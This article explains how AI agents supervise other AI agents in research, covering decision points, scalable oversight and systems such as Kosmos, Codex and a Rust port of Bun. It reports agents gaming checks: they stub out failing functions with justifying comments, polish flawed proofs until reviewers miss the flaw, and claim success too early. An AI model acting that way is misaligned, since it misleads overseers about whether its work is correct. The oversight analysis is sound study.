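# AI systems supervising other AI systems in research, and where human steering ends

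## What does it mean for one AI to supervise another in research?

In AI supervision of AI research, some AI agents work under the supervision of others. Worker agents do research tasks such as writing code, running experiments or drafting results. Supervisor agents assign these tasks, keep the workers on course, check what they produce or stop them. In most current systems, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, where it writes code, executes it, reads the output and picks the next step.

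An AI system that supervises others in research has a role much like that of a laboratory head, who picks the problems, keeps students focused on them, reads drafts and ends projects that aren't making progress. But developers can split these jobs among different agents, or between agents and people, and an AI system that does one of them well may do another badly.

### The decisions in a research project

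King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes science as a loop in which existing knowledge raises questions, the questions lead to hypotheses, experiments test the hypotheses, and the observations change what scientists know. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a page of a Harvard handbook, divides similar ground into six stages, from literature review to drafting, with a researcher who reviews and steers between them. To find out who is in charge of a project, though, it helps to list its decisions rather than its stages.

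Suppose a company's chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear, and it drops a correct answer as soon as somebody objects. An engineer proposes adding training examples in which the assistant politely keeps to a correct answer under pressure. A small study could test whether this helps.

Somebody first has to choose that question, and so decide that sycophancy deserves the month's computing budget more than, say, invented citations do. The second decision is how to measure success. One option is the flip rate, the share of correct answers that the chatbot gives up when a user objects without offering a reason. User ratings would be cheaper and probably worse. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that human judgements can favour sycophantic responses, so higher ratings might mean more sycophancy. The third decision is the design,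 which includes the test questions, the model to compare against and the number of training runs. Fourth, whoever runs the experiment has to decide what to do about problems such as a run that crashed halfway. The fifth decision is how to interpret the result. A lower flip rate could mean that the chatbot became more honest, or just that it started ignoring objections. Last, someone accepts the result, which in practice means building on it, publishing it or putting the change into the product.

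Human steering means that a person chooses the question, the measure of success, the direction of the work, or which results to accept. An engineer who looks at the first results and asks for a test on medical questions is steering, while one who restarts a crashed job is not.

### What a supervisor does

Directing means deciding what the workers should do next, and it can happen at two levels in one project. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), a scientist directs at the higher level by choosing the hypothesis for each round. At the lower level, a director agent tests that hypothesis by sending queries to other agents that write code or search the literature.

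Keeping workers on task is a much narrower job. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes the instructions for a supervisor agent that does almost nothing else. The supervisor must keep each worker on its approved direction for at least 60 ticks (the environment's time steps) and prevent "premature pivots". It may not propose research questions, recommend topics or suggest changes to code. It has authority over the workers but no say in what they study, so a reader who learns only that an AI "supervised" a project knows very little about who chose its direction.

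Checking means judging whether what the workers did is right. A checker can confirm that the code computes the flip rate correctly, and many checks go no further, but a checker can also ask whether the flip rate was a sensible thing to compute.

The remaining function is to stop work or escalate it to someone with more authority. Stopping can be quite mechanical. The Kempner Institute, for example, advises researchers to give every loop a stopping criterion and a budget. Escalation takes more judgement. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes a five-level scale of autonomy in experiments. At the third level, the AI designs routine experiments and adapts the plan, but refers major failures, budget changes and "consequential interpretations" to humans. The weakness is that an agent may mistake a consequential result for a routine one and not refer it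 to anyone.

### Helping a person judge, or judging in the person's place

People often confuse two uses of AI checking. An AI can help a person reach a verdict, or it can give the final verdict itself, after which the project continues.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI assistance to help people judge work they could not judge alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the aim as empowering a less capable evaluator to oversee a more capable model. DiscoveryAgent's audit agents, for example, answer a scientist's questions about the research record, trace claims to their evidence and rerun analyses. Queen and colleagues report that scientists who worked with audit agents identified 14 times more valid errors than scientists who reviewed the work by hand. They also ran an auditor without a scientist on records into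 which they had inserted false claims. It reached an F1 score of 96.5%, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct. The technology is much the same in both experiments, but if a research pipeline proceeded on the second auditor's results alone, no person would have judged the work.

The two uses can also differ in how well they work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge decides. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% on their prior beliefs to 57.6% after the debate. Weaker AI models showed no such benefit as judges. A method that helps a person may therefore do little for the AI system that replaces the person. The human result is modest, since more than four in ten verdicts were still wrong, and the comparison does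 not cover AI judges as strong as the debaters.

How closely a person follows the work is a separate matter. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" among the ways to keep AI under oversight, but definitions of the first term vary. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines it as the capability for human intervention in every decision, while *Principles into Practice*, which concerns military AI, describes a pilot who explicitly authorises each stage. The stricter sense, in which a person must approve each step, is more useful for research. A human on the loop watches and may intervene, so the work can continue while that person is away, whereas work with a human in the loop must wait for approval.

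Real projects mix the two. *HLER* (2026), which describes a chain of agents for empirical economics, puts human decision gates at the choice of hypotheses, the evaluation of intermediate results and the decision to pursue a manuscript. Between the gates the agents work alone. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, imagines something close to the pure on-the-loop case, where people evaluate the output of a fully automated research process as it appears and step in only if they find a problem. (Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.)

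### Why some work is harder to check

Some research tasks are hard to check, whether a person or an AI system does the checking. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into crisp and fuzzy, a distinction it credits to the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as writing the program that computes the flip rate, have clear criteria of success on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. A fuzzy task in the sycophancy study is deciding whether the chatbot gave in when it wrote a reply like "You may have a point, though most sources give the earlier date."

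Fuzziness is different from difficulty. A proof can take years to find and still be a crisp task, while judging whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy but easy, since people do it reliably even though nobody can write down an exact rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement on it is systematically wrong, so that a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct. One of their examples is inferring from indirect tests whether an advanced AI system is safe, when nobody can safely deploy it to find out. Another is steering a whole body of research and dividing resources between its branches. They argue from this that automated research could accumulate errors that no one notices.

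Even a well-defined task tends to involve judgment calls. When an agent tests a model for bad behaviour, as they point out, it has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to present what it found. A person who delegates only the running of the test therefore also delegates some of those choices.

### One study, run three ways

The sycophancy study can now go ahead under three divisions of labour.

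| Decision | A person directs every step | A person sets only the goal and the measure | AI sets the goal and the measure too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Person | Person | Supervisor agent, from a broad brief such as "make the chatbot more trustworthy" |
| Measure of success | Person | Person | Supervisor agent |
| Design | Person, perhaps with suggestions from a worker agent | Supervisor agent | Supervisor agent |
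| Running | Worker agents, one approved job at a time | Worker agents, without waiting for approval | Worker agents, without waiting for approval |
| Interpretation | Person | Supervisor agent, in a report to the person | Supervisor agent |
| Acceptance | Person | Person | Supervisor agent, or a person who reads the finished report |

The middle column matches the workflow that *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) recommends for mathematics and machine learning. The researcher brings a question and outlines goals, metrics, constraints and approaches already tried. The agent then runs one experiment after another for hours or days without waiting for human input. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a system that extends into the right-hand column because one of its agents proposes new objectives as the work proceeds. In its "co-pilot"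 mode, scientists accept or revise those objectives; in "semi-pilot", they only review the analysis of results; and in "autopilot", they do neither.

As an invented example, suppose the full test has 200 questions. On 100 of them the chatbot first answers correctly and the user wrongly objects; on the other 100 it first answers wrongly and the user corrects it. Before the training change, the chatbot gives up 40 of its correct answers and accepts 80 of the corrections, so it ends up with the right answer on 140 questions (60 kept and 80 corrected). Afterwards it gives up only 5 correct answers but accepts only 20 corrections, so it ends up with the right answer on 115 (95 kept and 20 corrected). The flip rate has dropped from 40% to 5%, but the chatbot gets fewer questions right because the training has made it less likely to change its answer even when the user is correct.

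A person who directs every step and reads the conversations along the way has a fair chance of noticing the stubbornness. In the middle column, a lot depends on how the person wrote the measure. If it covers only the first hundred questions, a supervisor agent can check every line of code and correctly confirm the 5% without reporting the stubbornness. In the right-hand column, one agent both chooses the measure and judges the result by it, so whatever it overlooks when choosing, it is likely to overlook again when judging. But it is also quite possible that a good AI system would have thought of the second hundred questions at the start, when a busy engineer did not. Finding out which happens more often would take empirical evidence that the table does not provide.

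It also cannot show how good the research is. King, who grades systems from 0 (an ordinary tool) to 5 (a system that finds important problems by itself), argues for reporting autonomy separately from capability, because a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter test of autonomy, based on the outermost feedback loop that an agent can reliably close with no mandatory human decision inside it. A required signature counts against autonomy on this test, but an optional review of the results does not. According to King, as of August 2026 people still choose the domains most systems work in and largely fix their objectives in advance. That places most current practice in the first two columns.

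### Where the idea came from

Engineers had a theory of supervision long before research agents existed. In supervisory control, a term that the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to define, a computer runs a process such as a pipeline or a remote manipulator through its own control loop, while a human supervisor reprograms it from time to time and monitors what it reports. The computer handles whatever needs a fast reaction, and the supervisor deals with the problems that nobody has managed to automate.

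In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for training AI on tasks too complex for a person to evaluate unaided. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. The system then learns to imitate the whole team, which makes the next team stronger, and the process repeats. The person is needed because there is no outside score, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the parts. The experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of the person on five toy problems, so they leave open whether people can split up real research this way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that each generation of agents help the user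 evaluate the next. For example, one agent might run experiments and write a paper while another reviews whether the experiments were sound and the paper accurate. The scheme assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) relies instead on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. It proves that with perfect debaters a judge of limited computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger than the class of problems whose answers the judge could check directly.

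All three proposals were meant to strengthen a human judge, but each also describes how the human's role could shrink. Christiano and colleagues remark that a sophisticated enough system might even take over choosing the subquestions. Leike and colleagues have the user do less and less of the evaluation as trust grows, and they leave open whether errors accumulate along the way. Irving and colleagues suggest that, because human time is expensive, a model trained to predict the human verdict could judge most debates.

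Leike, by then at OpenAI, went further in 2022 and proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up alignment research and then help align its successors. He again argued that evaluating ideas is easier than inventing them, so people could generate many ideas by machine and keep the best. A reply in the forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that optimising for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer creates bad incentives. OpenAI still adopted the goal. Its *Our approach to alignment research* includes training AI systems to do alignment research, and in 2023 the company gave a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, four years to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI by building a trustworthy "human-level" AI alignment researcher. The AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with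 Jan Leike* (2023) discusses this plan.

Such a researcher could match the best human experts and still work under human supervision. Carlsmith distinguishes building one from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. People could move toward hand-off gradually, giving up the six decisions of the sycophancy study one at a time. The question is which of these decisions can pass to AI, and on what evidence.

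## How is an AI supervisor built into a research workflow?

Developers can build a supervisor agent from a standard language model without special training. They instruct the model to manage other agents and give it tools for starting them, sending them messages and reading their results. The program around the model, called a harness, runs these tools and can enforce rules that no agent can override. Research systems differ mainly in what each agent sees, which agent can reject work, and when the system waits for a person.

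### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a person supplies the goal and the measure for the sycophancy study, and a supervisor agent manages the rest. One cycle would have seven steps. Most of the real examples below come from Google's AI co-mathematician, a workspace for mathematical research described in *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026).

1. Receive the goal. The supervisor sees the person's request and any attached files. It may ask questions before work starts, such as whether a chatbot that ignores valid corrections would count as a success. In the co-mathematician, the top agent (the project coordinator) turns this conversation into a written research question and a list of goals, and the user has to approve them before the project moves on.

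2. Split the goal. The supervisor sees the approved goals and may divide them into jobs, here writing the test questions, training the new chatbot and scoring both versions. It may also hold a job back, since scoring has to wait for training. The co-mathematician opens one or more "workstreams" for each goal, and each workstream has a coordinator agent of its own.

3. Assign the workers. The supervisor writes a brief for each worker and may choose which tools the worker gets. Workers often start with no knowledge of the project, so a thin brief is expensive. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), which deals with agents that search the web, workers with only a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or look up facts that the main agent had already confirmed.

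4. Collect the evidence. The supervisor sees whatever the workers send back, which could be a full log, a folder of files or a one-page summary. It may reply with new instructions. Agents in the co-mathematician save their work, including failed attempts, to a file system that all of them can read.

5. Check the work. The supervisor may run tests or send the work to separate reviewer agents. A coding agent in the co-mathematician can't mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer has accepted both the code and the expected answers in the tests. Without that second condition, a worker could pass a test by changing the expected answer.

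6. Accept, return or stop. The supervisor now sees a verdict and a list of objections. It may accept the job, return it with the objections, or end it. A workstream in the co-mathematician is complete only when every reviewer has approved its report.

7. Escalate to a person. When a job keeps failing, the supervisor sees repeated rejections and may ask for help. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a computer search that is too slow to finish. The project coordinator tells the mathematician so and asks for an idea that would shorten the search.

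The rule in step 5 is part of the harness, so a worker cannot bypass it to finish early. An instruction to be careful would be much weaker. Zheng and colleagues report that agents working on hard problems often invent lemmas, skip details and claim success too soon.

### A central controller

In the simplest arrangement, one agent directs all the others. In Codex Multiagent-v2, a multi-agent version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a root agent delegates research tasks to subagents and writes the final report from what they return.

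*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, lists the tools that Codex gives its main agent to start a subagent, send it input, resume it, wait for it and close it. The model decides when to use each tool and what task to assign. The harness limits the depth of the hierarchy by switching off the delegation tools at the lowest level.

A model that has these tools may still make little use of them. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) gave several agents permission to delegate parts of large programming tasks. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, started 4 to 20 subagents, but in 29 of 30 runs they wrote none of the product's code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same permission and delegated in every run on the hard tasks, but rarely on easier ones.

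In Codex, a person sets the task at the start and can check on the agents later. OpenAI's documentation page *Subagents* explains how users can open and read any agent's thread. It also states that Codex starts subagents only when users explicitly ask for them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a later study of source code, describes a setting with three options: no delegation, delegation on request, and delegation on the agent's own initiative. With the third option, the person no longer decides whether there will be a supervisor.

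Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 also has a central controller, but it organises experiments as a tree search. Each experiment can lead to several variations, and the controller chooses which branches to extend. A separate agent writes the paper at the end. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* ran both systems on questions from published papers. At the start, people supplied the research question and the experimental set-up, such as a trained model to study.

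Central control makes it easy to keep a project coherent, but every worker depends on the same plan. One task in those experiments was to find out whether a game-playing neural network plans its moves ahead. Both systems did badly, and their records suggest that an early, unsuitable choice of what to look for inside the network held back their later analyses. Station, the environment the paper introduces, has no central controller, and its agents choose their own directions.

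### Agents that criticise and rank hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses its agents mainly to decide what is worth testing. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, places it among systems whose agents criticise one another and improve proposals over several rounds, while human experts keep oversight. As Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Kosmos*, Co-Scientist generates hypotheses through repeated cycles of reasoning but doesn't perform or analyse experiments. People steer this version at two points, when they set the problem and when they choose which hypotheses to test in a laboratory. A more recent extension of Co-Scientist is reported to have made discoveries autonomously in a computational application, which needs no laboratory work.

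A system that produces a hundred hypotheses needs a way to rank them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI scientists, lists tournament selection as one method. A judge, usually another language model, compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one. Comparing every pair among a hundred would take 4,950 matches, so it helps to keep a rating for each hypothesis that carries over from one match to the next.

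The Elo system, which chess players use, provides one. If hypothesis A has rating Ra and hypothesis B has rating Rb, the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

When a hypothesis rated 1200 is matched against one rated 1400, its expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)), or about 0.24, so it should win about 24% of the time if there are no draws. After the match, each rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the constant is 32, the weaker hypothesis would gain about 24 points from a win, while a win for the stronger one would move each rating by about 8.

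A high rating doesn't show that a hypothesis is true. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every hypothesis would leave all the predictions unchanged. Even if all hundred hypotheses are false, one of them will finish first. A win means only that the judge preferred one text to another, so if the judge favors confident prose, confidently written hypotheses will rank higher. The ranking is useful for deciding which hypotheses to test first, provided someone then tests them.

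### A shared record

A single controller can't keep all the findings from two hundred agent runs in its context, the text that a language model can take into account at one time. Kosmos, Edison Scientific's system for research on existing datasets, instead uses a shared, structured record that Mitchener and colleagues call a world model. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten tasks that analyse the data or search the literature, adds summaries of their results to the world model, and queries it to choose the next cycle's tasks. It stops when it judges the objective complete, then writes a report that links each statement to a paper or a piece of code.

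A run can last 12 hours, and the scientist can't intervene between cycles. Human steering therefore happens before and after a run, and it has a large influence. The results of several runs changed depending on how people had prepared the data, and the direction of the research is sensitive to how they phrase the objective.

At the end of the workflow, a person has to check which claims are true. Expert evaluators checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for those from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that interpreted or combined results. If the interpretations that shape the next cycle are no more accurate than those in the final reports, part of the planning is based on unreliable claims. Checking is also a lot of work, because an average report contains 75 to 100 claims (three or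 four "discovery narratives" of about 25 claims each). At the measured error rate, about 15 to 20 of them would be wrong.

People can also steer a good deal at the end. For one of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles, found that the results after the eighth formed a more cohesive story, and rewrote the titles and summaries of those results by hand. Kosmos then produced a final report from the edited version.

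### A coordinator beside a human expert

The co-mathematician also has a coordinator at the top, but the user can talk to it while the other agents work. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory. The problem is whether every finite group has a description, made of generators and relations, in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. He typed in the statement, and the system opened two workstreams, one to prove it and one to disprove it.

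One workstream returned a proof that a reviewer agent had rejected. Lackenby read it anyway, found the strategy clever, and realised from the reviewer's criticism that he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the repair, the system wrote out a complete proof, and he then generalised the result himself. A reviewer agent also gave direction as well as checking the work. According to the log, the workstream had been ready to stop at a sharper conjecture during the review, and a reviewer agent suggested the method for proving the original one.

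Lackenby thinks the co-mathematician works best when the user knows the area. The published cases are successes, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found it less effective. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs mathematics benchmarks, tested the system without an expert, giving it 48 very hard problems in a special mode with no opening conversation and no outside help. It solved 48% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mostly runs on, had solved 19%. Some of that gain must come from extra computation, since the system could call the model an unlimited number of times, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of coordination and review.

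### One engineer and 64 agents

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, was an engineering project rather than a scientific one, but there is an unusually detailed account of what the person in charge did. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of its crashes. In May 2026 he used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the work took 11 days and about 50 agent workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once, and cost roughly $165,000 at public prices. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is writing about his employer's product.

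Each workflow was a loop in which one agent wrote or changed some code, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. All the agents were Claude, but the reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote them, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. The reviews caught real bugs, including one in code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice.

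Two checks came from outside the model. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors after the first translation, and the workflows used the list of errors as a queue of jobs. The workflows then used Bun's existing test suite, which has more than a million individual checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig version.

The compiler alone would have been a weak check, because code can compile without working. When Sumner asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, some of them replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

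Sumner decided that the port was worth trying, all at once, and that the Rust code should closely follow the old structure. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before releasing the agents on all 1,448. He then read outputs, looked for problems and had Claude edit the loops that produced them. Before merging the new code into Bun's main version, he confirmed that the tests were really running and tried some commands himself. He did not yet consider the merged code ready for release.

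The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked an assumption also performed a step the feature needed. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of the version that users receive, so the feature worked for the developers and failed for users. A reviewer comparing the Zig and Rust code could easily miss this.

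Liu (2026), a critic of the port, objects that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code, that no human has read all of it, and that passing the tests isn't enough. Liu argues that engineers who don't understand their code won't know where to look when it fails. Sumner answers that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand a mechanical translation of it. He also says that he read a lot of the code side by side and checked that the reviewers were catching discrepancies. That concerns the review process and doesn't answer Liu's objection that no human has read all the code.

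A translation is right if it does what the original did, and Bun's test suite recorded much of that behavior. Most research, such as an agent's study of sycophancy, lacks this advantage because it has no earlier version to match.

### Choosing the checker, the evidence and the powers

Using the same model as worker and checker is convenient and makes the checker as capable as the worker. The Bun reviewers show that a separate context and hostile instructions can be enough to find serious bugs. The main argument for a different model is the risk of correlated errors, meaning mistakes that several systems tend to make on the same cases. Ding and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, when the developers of the chemistry agent ChemCrow found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed outcomes in its own work. Station pauses its agents every 50 time steps for a self-assessment.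 To make the reassessment more independent, GPT-5.5 writes all the answers, whichever model an agent normally runs on. How much independence a different model adds is an empirical question. A compiler or test suite is safer where it can do the job, because it doesn't share the model's tendencies.

The designer also has to decide whether the supervisor reads full logs or only a report. Reports take up less of the supervisor's context and help it focus on the whole project. A checker that never sees the worker's reasoning also can't be persuaded by it. But *SearchSwarm* notes that a main agent can't tell a well-supported conclusion from a hallucination if it sees only a report without sources, so its system requires workers to cite them. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) adds a verifier that checks each report before the main agent receives it and sends failed reports back for more research.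 A second verifier checks the final answer.

Even a report with sources can leave out how many attempts came before it. Suppose a worker tries 20 versions of the sycophancy training, none of which has any real effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A report on that one version could be accurate in every line, with the other 19 recorded only in the log. Missing records also make published systems hard to check. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The co-mathematician and Codex both provide a summary by default and the details on request.

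A checker that can block work prevents premature claims of success, but it also gives the worker a reason to please the checker. Zheng and colleagues saw this go wrong in two ways. In relatively rare cases, by their account, an agent that couldn't repair a flawed argument kept revising it until the reviewers no longer detected the flaw. In other cases the agents never agreed, and repeated revision made the reasoning worse, a pattern known as a "death spiral". A limit on time or rounds solves only the second problem.

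Software enforces a stop better than instructions do, whoever has the power to order it. After some of Bun's tests used up the machine's memory and disk, Sumner decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system cap what each process could use. The machine still crashed several times. Stopping an agent also doesn't have to waste its work. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, gives a subagent that has run out of time one final turn to hand over what it has.

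The last choice is when to call a person. Waiting for approval at every step would remove most of the speed, but Kosmos runs without such stops, so a scientist who notices a wrong turn has to wait for the run to end. If the agents call a person only when they get stuck, no person is called when a worker polishes an argument until the reviewers accept it. Zheng and colleagues also find that current models are far worse than people at judging how to handle unexpected difficulties. That is a reason to add fixed points for human approval, like those in HLER, for instance before an agent changes the measure of success or spends most of the budget.

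It also matters what the person sees when the system calls them in. Lackenby's proof began as a rejected draft, and a system that showed him only approved results would have hidden that draft.

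## Why is supervision passing from people to AI?

Lackenby could read a rejected proof because he was following two workstreams on one problem. Agents inside the large AI companies now produce far more than anyone could read that way. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent work a week for closer examination, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures the company released in September. Human reviewers see the 50 or so with the highest priority, roughly one in 2,000.

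The case for letting AI do more of the supervising rests on three claims. The first is that human attention is scarce, and agents produce work faster than people can review it. The second is that checking work is often easier than doing it, so an AI system good enough to do the work should be good enough to check it. The third is that AI judgement keeps improving, so fewer and fewer decisions will need a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains most of this argument, while the second claim goes back to Leike's early proposals.

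Anthropic and OpenAI both still see a role for human supervision. If AI systems started building their own successors, Anthropic expects most human effort would move to oversight and verification. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision. But the same premises could also support handing much more of the supervision to AI, so it matters which of them anyone has measured.

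### What a slow reviewer costs

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a share h of the original time stays at the old speed and everything else goes s times faster, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

A project that takes people 100 days might involve 80 days of work and 20 days of review. Agents that are 50 times faster finish the work in 1.6 days. Review still takes 20 days, so the project takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster. The table compares some ways to speed the project up further.

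| Arrangement | Agents' time (days) | Human time (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Agents do the work 50 times faster, people review it | 1.6 | 20 | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| Agents do the work 100 times faster, people review it | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Agents at 50 times, and AI help lets people review twice as fast | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
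| Agents at 50 times, and AI takes over three quarters of the review at that speed | 1.9 | 5 | 6.9 | 14.5 |

Review originally took only a quarter as long as the work. Once agents do the work in almost no time, review takes up 93% of the schedule. Doubling the agents' speed then saves less than a day, while handing most of the review to AI saves two weeks, so anyone who wants to speed up such a project will try to shorten the review first.

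The fourth row shows the alternative that scalable oversight offers, in which people still give every verdict, but with help. To match the last row, they would have to review almost four times faster than before.

In real projects, review can be more or less of a bottleneck than in this example. Faster agents usually produce more output, which takes more time to review. On the other hand, a training run that needs two days of computing takes two days whether a person or an agent starts it. If 10 of the original 80 days of work were computing time that no agent could shorten, the project would go only 3.2 times faster with human review, and delegating three quarters of the review would raise that to 6.

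The arithmetic also leaves out mistakes. If the AI reviewer misses something, the team may have to repeat the whole project. At 6.9 days per attempt, it could start over twice and still finish in 20.7 days, just ahead of a team with human reviewers. Delegating review can therefore save time even with a fairly careless reviewer, as long as the missed mistakes show up on their own, as they do when software crashes. A mistake that nobody discovers adds no days, so by this measure the project looks like a success.

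### The evidence that attention is scarce

Human code review has become a limit on how fast Anthropic can work. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and in May Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic reports a similar problem with choosing what to work on, because employees who work with the models come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

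OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for about 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. If researchers did nothing but review, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more research, and Anthropic itself says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to work out what the figure implies. If each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. His note is itself a small example of the trend it describes, because Claude checked the mathematics and no second person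 did.

Of the three premises, scarcity has the best support. It shows that a company must cut back on something, but the company could have its agents produce less instead of reducing human review. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued for something like this across the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully automating their own improvement, though Amodei still opposes a pause. If the risks make a slower pace worth having, the days that human review adds aren't simply a loss. The case for substituting AI review then also needs the premise that the extra speed is worth what people give up for it, which no measurement can settle.

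### Is checking easier than doing?

In some research, supervision is clearly passing from people to AI. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Although finding a good speed-up takes skill, a clock and a fixed set of tests can confirm it without any human attention.

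When applied to research in general, the premise is an assumption. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why checking could get harder as AI does more. Automated research might rely on mathematics that people find hard to follow, and people may find AI errors harder to notice than their own. Delegation could itself weaken the human check, because researchers who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee quoted by the company described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

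Chan and colleagues also see ways that automation could make oversight easier. Unlike human researchers, agents leave logs of nearly everything they do, and companies can monitor them continuously, which people would hardly accept. Automation could also free researchers to spend more time on oversight, although Chan and colleagues note that researchers might use that time to build more capable systems instead.

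An AI system may be a poor checker of its own work, even when checking is easier than doing the work, because whatever caused it to make an error can also cause it to miss that error.

### Whose next step is better?

The third premise, that AI judgement is improving, has some direct evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. A session with a mistake that neither the engineer nor the judge noticed would therefore count as a success.

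A second test was more specifically about judgement. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

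The judge preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of the 129 moments (about 66). For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64% (about 83).

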